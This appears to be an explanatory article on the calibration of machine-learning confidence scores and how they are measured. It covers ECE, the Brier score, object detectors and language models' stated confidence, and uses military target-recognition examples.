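# Are machine-learning confidence scores calibrated enough to show to operators?

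## What does a confidence score say, and when is it calibrated?

A confidence score is a number, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100%, that a machine-learning model attaches to its answer. For example, an image classifier might label a picture "tank" with 90% confidence. The operator, the person who sees that output and decides or acts on it, will naturally take the number to mean that such labels are right nine times in ten. Scores are calibrated when they match the share of answers that are right. The model is overconfident if its scores are higher than that share and underconfident if they are lower.

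In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test in which an experimental target-recognition program was badly overconfident (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*; listed in Air Force Magazine, 2021). The program first worked on data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from a different sensor, used to find several missiles from almost straight above. Accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", while the program's confidence, by Simpson's account, was 90%. An operator who trusted that figure would have expected about 10 wrong alerts in every 100 and got about 75.

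This is one officer's spoken summary, and Defense One gives neither the number of images nor how confidence was measured. "90%" could be the average score or the share of answers that cleared some threshold. Even in the second case, at least 65 of every 100 answers were both confident and wrong. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear from the test which change caused the errors. Simpson blamed the training data, which did not match the new conditions.

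### From logits to a score

A typical classifier ends in one raw output per class, the logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and the class with the largest one becomes the answer. The softmax formula then turns them into scores. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, with z for a logit:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

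A classifier with three classes might give a picture logits of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 0 for car. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1.00, and they add up to 62.99. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The display shows the class with the highest score, as "tank, 87%".

The formula guarantees only that the three numbers are positive and sum to 1, as probabilities must. It doesn't take into account how often earlier pictures with similar logits turned out to show tanks. Multiplying the logits by 1.5, to get 6, 3 and 0, raises the score for tank to 0.950, while halving the original logits lowers it to 0.665. The label and the order of the classes stay the same in both cases, so the overall size of the logits can change the score a lot without any new reason to prefer one class to another.

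This happens with real images too. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) multiplied every pixel value in one photograph by a constant and ran the results through VGG-16, a standard image classifier. It reports a score of 0.92 for the original, 0.88 at 0.7 times the original values and 0.97 at 1.3 times. Brighter photographs may be easier to recognise, but the score could rise even if they weren't, because scaling up a set of logits always raises the top score.

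The rule that scores must sum to 1 causes a different problem. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture containing both animals. It outputs 0.5 and 0.5, which looks like indecision, though the network may have detected both clearly. The classifier must also label a picture of a cactus as cat or dog. Likewise, the three-class vehicle classifier has to divide 100% among tank, truck and car when the picture shows a combine harvester. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects published warnings about this, including "Just adding a softmax activation does not magically turn outputs into probabilities."

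Training pushes confidence scores towards the true frequencies. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the score given to the true class. If pictures of a certain kind show a tank 70% of the time, the average penalty on them is lowest when the score for tank is 0.7. But Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that this training doesn't guarantee that scores match the true frequencies, because a real model may be unable to represent them. Their counterexample has two classes spread evenly over overlapping ranges of one measurement, from −3 to 1 and from −1 to 3. Each class is equally likely inside the overlap, so the right score is 0.5 throughout it. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can only fit a smooth slope, so it gives scores above and below 0.5 there.

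"Confidence" is also computed in different ways. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audits models that choose among options supplied in text and finds three formulas called "confidence". The first is the largest probability. The second rescales that probability so that an even split among the options counts as zero. The third depends on how spread out the whole set of probabilities is. Applied to the tank example, they give 87%, 80% and 60% for the same output. Calibration in the usual sense refers to the largest probability, so an operator cannot read the third formula's 60% as a hit rate.

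A language model can write its confidence score as part of its answer, like the rest of its text, instead of having the score calculated by a formula. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes these self-reported scores as often mis-scaled, though they can still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### What calibration requires

The formal definition is short. A model is calibrated when, for every score p between 0 and 1,

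P(correct | score = p) = p

Confidence scores are calibrated if, among all the answers with score p, a fraction p are right. If a recognition system raises 100 alerts at 90%, about 90 of them should be correct. Chance will typically move the count up or down by three or so, so 86 correct alerts would be no evidence of a fault, but 25 would be overwhelming evidence. Few answers share exactly the same score, so testers have to group similar scores together. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy over these groups.

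Calibration is defined over groups of answers, but an operator usually faces one answer at a time. Lane (2025) illustrates the difference in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. A single answer scored 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, but ten answers scored 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right. So "tank, 90%" describes a vehicle only as a member of a group of past cases, and the score is useful only to the extent that the vehicle resembles those cases. In the Air Force test, the new cases no longer resembled the past ones.

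Most calibration tests also check only the class with the highest score. Lane points out that this can be inadequate where a less likely outcome would have severe consequences. In the example above, the 0.867 for "tank" could be well calibrated and the 0.016 for "car" still be inaccurate. If a car would mean civilians are present, the score for "car" may matter more to the decision than the score for "tank".

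### Calibrated scores can still be useless

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, whatever their scores. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the answers are right. Ranking is whether right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect ranking.

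These properties come apart easily. Suppose three systems each process 100 alerts and each get 70 right:

| System | Scores | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on every alert | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 0.99 on the 70 right alerts, 0.95 on the 30 wrong ones | No | 1.00 |
| C | 0.90 on 50 alerts (45 right), 0.50 on the other 50 (25 right) | Yes | 0.74 |

System A's scores match its record exactly but give an operator no reason to check one alert before another. System B's scores separate wrong alerts from correct ones perfectly, but it assigns 95% to alerts that are all wrong. An analyst who knew the right cutoff could use system B very well, but an operator who took its scores literally would be badly misled. With system C, an operator who has time to check half the alerts can check the 50 with low scores and catch 25 of the 30 errors.

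In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) built a system much like System A from a widely downloaded image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 labelled images, then used that figure as the confidence score for every answer on 40,000 others. Accuracy stayed at 85.14%, because the classifier's answers had not changed. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, far below the 2.59% achieved by temperature scaling, the standard correction. This was an excellent result on the most common measure of calibration, yet the scores could no longer distinguish one image from another. Log loss more than doubled, revealing the problem. A supplier who quotes only accuracy and a low calibration error has therefore not shown that the scores help anyone choose between cases.

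Most real systems fall between these extremes. Brom measured AUROC values from 0.80 to 0.96 for models that choose among text options. A correction that changes the scores but keeps their order does not change AUROC, so a model that ranks badly will still rank badly afterward. Researchers therefore treat separating right from wrong answers as its own task, which *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) studies as failure prediction.

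### What a detector's score leaves out

A classifier labels an image. A detector, the more common tool for surveillance imagery, first finds the objects in a picture, then reports a box, a class and a score for each one. Testers count a detection as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true object enough, often by at least half of the total area the two cover.

For an object detector, the score relates to precision, the share of reported objects that are really there. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) gives the standard reading that, of 100 detections scored at 0.9, 90 should be correct. Objects the detector missed have no score and are not counted. A detector first generates a huge number of boxes, and a filtering step then drops the weak and duplicate ones, so an operator sees only those that remain. *From Black-box to White-box* (2021)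 separates calibration before this step from calibration after it.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, call a detector "locally calibrated" if its scores are right for the objects it reports, and "globally calibrated" only if they are right for every location, including those where it reported nothing. Suppose a field contains 20 vehicles and a detector reports ten, each with a score of 0.9, and nine of the ten are real. The detector is perfectly calibrated locally but has missed 11 vehicles. The usual detector version of ECE would be zero. One of the measures that Conde and colleagues propose sums the squared errors and adds 1 for each missed object, which gives 11.9 here, including 11 for the missed vehicles.

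For an operator, then, a 90% score on a box applies only to that box and gives no assurance about the empty ground next to it. Even testers find that ground hard to assess, because, as Lane asks, how many non-objects are there in an empty image? There is no obvious answer.

### Why show the number at all

Designers show scores mainly so that people know when to step in. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. They argue that a good score also helps users decide how much to trust a system whose workings they cannot inspect. Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* reports US Army researchers' concern that, when software fuses many subtle signals, operators cannot always tell why it labels something a tank or how certain the label is.

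Confidence scores are also appealing when there are many targets, because they can help staff decide which cases to look at first, provided that the scores rank cases well. The US Army was already testing AI recognition of tanks in command-and-control experiments in 2025, according to *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* (Edwards, 2025). In the war with Iran, US and Israeli forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform, to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds.

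A confidence score still has to mean the same thing to everyone who reads it. In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an opinion piece, the military pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson imagine a soldier whose drone software gives three approaching men a 59% chance of being hostile. They warn that one soldier might read this as a coin toss and another as a near certainty. Their own explanation, that 59 times in 100 the group "will be deemed hostile", is also inaccurate, because it describes how often the software labels a group hostile. Calibration requires that 59 in 100 groups given this score are actually hostile.

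## How is miscalibration measured?

Testers measure miscalibration on labelled cases, for which they already know the right answer. They run the model on every case and note its score and whether its answer was right. To draw a reliability diagram, they sort the answers into bins of similar scores, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and plot one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

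Suppose a test produces 200 answers in three groups:

| Score | Answers | Share right | Gap (share right minus score) | Gap weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 85% | −0.10 | −0.050 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 70% | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 60% | +0.05 | +0.010 |

The first two points fall below the diagonal and the third above it, so this model is overconfident at high scores and slightly underconfident at low ones. Lane advises plotting each point at the bin's average score, because the middle of the bin can mislead when scores bunch at one end. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram leaves out how many answers each bin holds. A point based on five answers looks as reliable as one based on five thousand, unless the tester adds error bars or a histogram.

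The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − score_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, accuracy_b is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and score_b is the bin's average score. For the example, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.075. Weighted by bin size, the average gap between a bin's average score and its accuracy is 7.5 percentage points.

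### What the ECE hides

The formula drops the sign of each gap, so 0.075 could mean overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. Adding up the signed gaps gives what Lane calls the expected signed calibration error, which here is −0.055. The minus sign means the model is overconfident overall, but because 0.055 is smaller than 0.075, some of the gaps must be positive, which indicates underconfidence.

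An average also hides how large the gap is in the worst bin. The maximum calibration error is that gap, which here is 0.10 and occurs at the scores an operator is most likely to act on. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk uses, but it is unreliable in small tests, where the worst bin may be the one with the fewest answers.

The choice of bins matters too. If a tester merges the two lower groups above, the merged bin has an average score of 0.67 and 66% right answers. Its gap is only 0.01, and the ECE falls from 0.075 to 0.055 although the model hasn't changed. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can only lower the true error, given unlimited data, because opposite errors inside a bin cancel. In their most extreme construction, the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also took an image classifier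 with corrected scores and measured its remaining error on 25,000 images, using a root-mean-square version of ECE. With 15 bins, a common choice, the error looked like 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (Errors can also cancel between kinds of case, such as day and night images, and finer score bins won't reveal that.)

Adding bins only partly solves the problem, because each bin then holds fewer answers and chance alone can move its hit rate away from its score. ECE counts every such deviation as error. A perfectly calibrated model with the 200 scores in the table would still get an ECE of about 0.035 on average, nearly half the 0.075 in the example. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 answers per test, and the standard ECE was consistently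 substantial.

These two biases push in opposite directions, and the second depends on the model's accuracy. As a result, the number of bins can determine whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated, as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found for one family of image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A supplier's "ECE of 3%" therefore means little without the number of bins and the number of test cases.

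### Better estimates

The simplest fix is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. Many classifiers give most of their answers very high scores, so equal-width bins leave the top bin crowded and the lower ones nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates across three image datasets. However, some equal-mass bins become wide, and errors within a wide bin can cancel out and go undetected.

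A debiased estimate subtracts the error expected from chance alone. Roelofs and colleagues' own method, ECE-sweep, instead keeps adding bins as long as the hit rate rises from each bin to the next. They tested whether the choice of measure affects which correction a developer would pick. A developer using the standard ECE would have picked the best of three correction methods for 3 of 10 classifiers, compared with 7 using ECE-sweep. The sample is small, and which method counted as best depended on fitted curves, but the result suggests that a poor measure can lead developers to the wrong correction. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimate did better than ECE-sweep.

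Other measures avoid bins. Lane describes smooth ECE as averaging errors over neighbouring scores, with closer scores given more weight. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) sort the answers by score and multiply each answer's error by the next answer's error. An answer's error is its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its score. If the scores are calibrated, these products average about zero. If answers scored around 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, their errors average −0.10 and the products average +0.01, the square of that gap.

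No estimator of calibration error can be accurate for every possible model, however large the test. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof of this. A model's hit rate could, in principle, jump wildly between scores of 0.901 and 0.902, and no finite test would detect it. Estimates therefore rely on the assumption that the hit rate changes reasonably smoothly with the score, which seems mild because real classifiers probably don't jump like that. *V-ECE* (2026) adds that the usual estimators are not guaranteed to err on one side, so the true error may be higher than a low result suggests.

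The usual check covers only the top-scoring class. Class-wise ECE repeats the calculation for every class and averages the results, but it can miss errors in rare classes. For example, if a model gives "civilian car" a score of 0.001 in cases where such cars turn up 1% of the time, the score is too low by a factor of ten but adds only 0.009 to the error.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins. The tester squares the difference between each answer's confidence score and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then averages the squares over all answers. A lower Brier score is better. A right answer with a confidence score of 0.95 has a squared difference of 0.0025, and a wrong one has 0.9025. The full version does the same for every class. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*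 that it therefore covers more than the top label.

The Brier score mixes calibration with other things, but it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration part − separation part + base uncertainty

The calibration part is the average squared gap between score and hit rate. The separation part (Lane's term is "resolution") measures how far the groups' hit rates spread around the overall hit rate, and larger is better. Base uncertainty is the overall hit rate times the overall miss rate. The table shows this breakdown for the three alert systems from the previous section and the 200 answers above.

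| System | Calibration part | Separation part | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.70 on every alert | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| B: 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | 0.271 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.271 |
| C: 0.90 or 0.50, both accurate | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 |
| The 200 answers | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.185 | 0.181 |

Systems A and C both have an ECE of zero, but C has a better Brier score. System B has the worst total Brier score, though all of it comes from the calibration part, which a correction could remove.

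In the last row, perfect correction would lower the Brier score only from 0.181 to 0.175. Most of the score reflects how often the model is wrong, so a difference between two models' Brier scores can mainly reflect a difference in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of each model's Brier score that could be predicted from its accuracy. The model families then compared much as they had on ECE, which makes it less likely that the study's findings came from the choice of bins. Calculating the three-part split requires many answers with the same score, so testers with continuous scores have to use bins again.

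Log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. With two possible outcomes, the log loss for a wrong answer is 3.0 at a score of 0.95 and 6.9 at 0.999, whereas the Brier penalty rises only from 0.90 to 1.00. This helps expose a system that is occasionally certain and wrong. But Lane warns that one mistake in the ground truth can dominate the result. The loss also becomes infinite if the system gave a score of exactly zero to the outcome that occurred.

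### How many labelled cases a check needs

Suppose a supplier claims that alerts scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time. A tester checks 50 of them and finds 45 right. The observed rate is 90%, but a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of true rates compatible with a count, shows how little that settles. For an observed rate p among n cases, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

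If 45 of 50 predictions are correct, the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.96, which is consistent with the claimed 95%. A system that really was right 95% of the time would get 45 or fewer correct in about one in ten such tests. If 90 of 100 are correct, the observed rate is the same, but the interval runs from 0.83 to 0.94, which narrowly excludes 95%.

Even 100 cases are not many for detecting miscalibration. If the true rate is 90%, 100 cases give only about a 55% chance of showing that the claimed rate is wrong. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 200 cases, or about 1,000 if the true rate is 93%. These figures are for one score level and assume that the cases are independent, whereas a hundred video frames of the same parked truck are closer to one independent case than to a hundred.

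Roelofs and colleagues' simulations suggest that testers need more than 10,000 cases to detect a calibration error of 2% across a whole range of scores. With fewer than 500 cases, they can reliably detect only errors above 10%. Few fielded systems are likely to supply 10,000 confirmed outcomes quickly. When a test is very large, almost any real model will fail a check for perfect calibration, so it is more useful to measure how big the error is.

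### When is a detection "right"?

For object detectors, testers calculate ECE in the same way, with precision in place of accuracy. The result depends on how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as correct. Testers measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual threshold is 0.5. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) uses 0.5 both to fit its correction and to evaluate it, and warns that the choice can affect the results.

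A stricter threshold can change which detector looks better calibrated. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared several detectors on a standard set of photographs. Faster R-CNN and FCOS had similar calibration errors at a threshold of 0.50, but at 0.75 FCOS had a much lower error than Faster R-CNN.

The 0.5 IoU threshold is especially awkward for small objects, which are common in drone imagery. If a predicted box is the right size but sits two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too high, the IoU is 0.87 for an object of 32 by 96 pixels and 0.30 for one of 4 by 12, so only the larger detection counts as correct. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied detections of people in infrared drone images. Among those that failed the 0.5 threshold and had no other person nearby to confuse the match, 83.8% counted as correct under a distance-based measure that doesn't penalise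 small objects more. The exact share depends on how that measure, which Zhang and Su favour, defines a correct detection, but the typical box in this group was off-centre by only 4.5 pixels, on people about 22 pixels from corner to corner. An operator who only wants to know whether someone is there would call many of these detections right, though one who needs exact coordinates might not.

Some measures also account for how well the detected boxes overlap the true ones. Localisation-aware ECE, which Lane describes, compares the score with precision multiplied by average IoU. Suppose 100 detections have a score of 0.9, 90 of them are real, and the average IoU of those 90 is 0.8. Ordinary ECE is zero, but localisation-aware ECE is 0.18, the difference between 0.9 and 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A developer who tuned the detector to the localisation-aware measure would display "72%" for objects that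 are there 90% of the time.

Detectors also produce many boxes with scores near zero, which can hide miscalibration in the rest. If 900 boxes score 0.02 and 2% of them are real, while 100 boxes score 0.90 and only 60% are real, the ECE is 0.03. Without the low-scoring boxes, which an operator would probably never see, it is 0.30. Testers should therefore measure calibration on the boxes that the display will show.

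That still leaves out objects with no box. Conde and colleagues also propose a measure that treats every missed object as a false alarm with a score of 1. In the earlier example, where the detector found nine of 20 vehicles and raised one false alarm, this increases the calibration error from zero to 0.52.

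## Are current networks overconfident?

Some current networks are overconfident, but not all. In 2017, overconfidence looked like a general property of deep networks. Researchers have since found that some newer image classifiers are well calibrated and others are underconfident. Calibration varies at least as much among language models.

### The 2017 finding

Small neural networks of the early 2000s usually gave well-calibrated scores on yes-or-no tasks, but Guo and colleagues found that deeper networks did not. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, and its average score was well above its accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, two deep networks had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%. Most of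 the other combinations of network and dataset had ECEs between 4% and 10%.

Their explanation starts from log loss, which can keep falling after a network has got the labels right. For the earlier tank picture with logits of 4, 2 and 0, multiplying the logits by 1.5 raises the score for tank from 0.867 to 0.950 and cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.05. A large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, so bigger logits reduce the loss on almost every one of them. But it still makes mistakes on new pictures. If a new vehicle with the same logits is really a truck, the same multiplication increases the loss from 2.1 to 3.1.

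Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet lost calibration late in training while gaining a little accuracy. Its log loss on test pictures got worse as its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. Making networks deeper or wider also increased the expected calibration error (ECE), as did weakening weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these design changes caused the miscalibration.

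The same pattern also appears in newer models. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked two image classifiers during training and the language model Llama 3 during fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions. In all three, ECE was lowest early on and then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. They also changed the training method, which gives better evidence about the cause. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 had 81.3% accuracy and an ECE of 17.2%. Adding penalties that tied the final model to its own early version gave 80.9% accuracy and an ECE of 3.6%. Tying it to a late version instead gave an ECE of 9.7%, so much of the overconfidence seems to come from the later stages of training.

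### Newer image classifiers

By 2021 the link between higher accuracy and worse calibration no longer held across designs. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate and best calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters central to a ResNet. The Vision Transformer divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another.

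Guo's pattern held within most model families, with larger models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Longer pretraining had the same effect in a ResNet-type family. The number of pretraining images made almost no difference to calibration. One ResNet-type model had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspected that architecture mattered most, but they did not prove it.

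In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three established designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and three that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the current-generation models were more accurate but worse calibrated, and they were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt's scores were too low throughout the range, they averaged about 77%.

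Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. Before scaling, ConvNeXt's error was larger but simpler, since most of it came from scores that were consistently too low.

It is unclear why the newer models are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining and regularisation (training methods that discourage overfitting) as possible causes, but did not separate their effects. Regularisation is plausible. Label smoothing, for example, lowers the training target for the true class from 1 to something like 0.9, so ever-larger logits no longer reduce the loss.

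Hekler and colleagues then ran the models on 97 variants of ImageNet. Ninety-five came from applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and pixelation, at five severities. The other two were ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them.

Accuracy fell for every model, but calibration changed in different directions. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the established models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the current-generation ones. The likely reason is that distribution shift tends to raise scores relative to accuracy. This worsens an overconfident model's calibration but cancels some of an underconfident model's error, so the lower ECE was partly luck.

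Correcting an underconfident model can worsen its calibration when conditions change. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with an average score of 77%, and its developer raises the scores by about nine points. In fog, accuracy drops to 65% and the average uncorrected score to 67%. The uncorrected scores are now two points too high on average, while the corrected ones are about eleven points too high.

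Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. It worsened EVA's calibration even on the milder ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, the correction worked well on ImageNet-V2 but worsened calibration on ImageNet-A. It still helped ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both sets. Even under severe shift, the corrected current-generation models had lower ECEs than the corrected established ones.

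### The pattern did not carry over to medical images

Few operators look at ImageNet photographs, so the medical part of the study may matter more to them. Hekler and colleagues took ResNet, Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT models that had already learned from ImageNet and fine-tuned them on four sets of medical images:

- 780 breast ultrasound images
- 5,586 chest X-rays of children
- 10,015 photographs of skin lesions
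- 109,309 retinal scans

The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. ResNet, the standard example of an overconfident network since 2017, did better on both measures than the much newer BEiT. Temperature scaling helped about as much on the skin images as it had on ordinary photographs, but less on the other three datasets.

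The apparent robustness to shift disappeared too. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, calibration error rose with the error rate for all four designs, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the ImageNet result came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures, not from the architectures. The study shows that a model's calibration on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to its calibration elsewhere. Because it used only one version of each design, it can't show that convolutions are always the better choice for medical images.

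### Two kinds of confidence in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At every step, a softmax gives each possible token a probability. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability of that token can serve as a confidence score, much as in an image classifier. Longer answers need a formula that combines the probabilities of many tokens. A common choice is the geometric mean, which gives 0.6 for two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4.

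A stated confidence, such as "90%" or "fairly sure", is text the model generates when the user asks how sure it is, and it need not match the probability the model assigns to its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training text shows a model how people sound when they are sure, but not how often those people are right. Phrases like "fairly sure" also have to be converted to numbers before anyone can check their calibration. Stated scores are nevertheless common, because commercial providers often withhold token probabilities.

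Raw language models, the text predictors that post-training turns into assistants, are trained with log loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all of them, even small ones, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. On mathematics problems, they became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering. Many post-trained models were also miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

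A small calculation shows why. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning instead rewards right answers. A model that picks A with probability q earns an average reward of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, though A is still right only 70% of the time. (Developers usually add terms that slow this drift.)

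*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested how the training method affects calibration by training one small Qwen model in different ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss on example answers, gave well-calibrated scores. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy but left the scores less well calibrated. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning restored its calibration, so the loss of calibration seems reversible.

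The evidence on stated confidence is more mixed. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which assistants overstated their confidence, and other work suggesting that reinforcement learning for reasoning can improve stated scores. A developer therefore can't infer the quality of one kind of score from the other.

### Stated confidence in recent models

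In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions, asking each question three times. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Answering at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random strategy, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

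Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. Nearly all of its stated scores were either close to 25% or above 80%. Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in the test, so a later release date does not guarantee better calibration.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested still newer models that September. In one exercise they read values from pictures of charts and stated their confidence:

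| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Gap (right minus stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | −0.8 points |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | +7.8 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | +6.2 points |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | +1.5 points |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | +5.4 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | −13.5 points |

Four of the six models were underconfident on average, and Gemini-3.1-Pro was clearly overconfident. Each row is based on 102 answers to variants of only 34 questions, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

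GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here, but it was less accurate when it had to find and combine facts from a folder of financial documents. It was right 82.9% of the time when the folder held only relevant documents and 78.9% when it also held irrelevant ones. Fable 5 fell from 89.4% to 77.9%. Sánchez writes that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. A model like that can look calibrated on easy questions, which it nearly always gets right, and still be overconfident on harder ones. The test, by a start-up, was small, with 41 questions run three times, and Sánchez found that some of its conclusions depended on how the automatic grader marked answers.

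There are some signs of improvement across model generations. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models gave verdicts that agreed better with their stated confidence. But a model can be consistent with itself and still be wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a calibration test would provide.

### Vision-language and robot-control models

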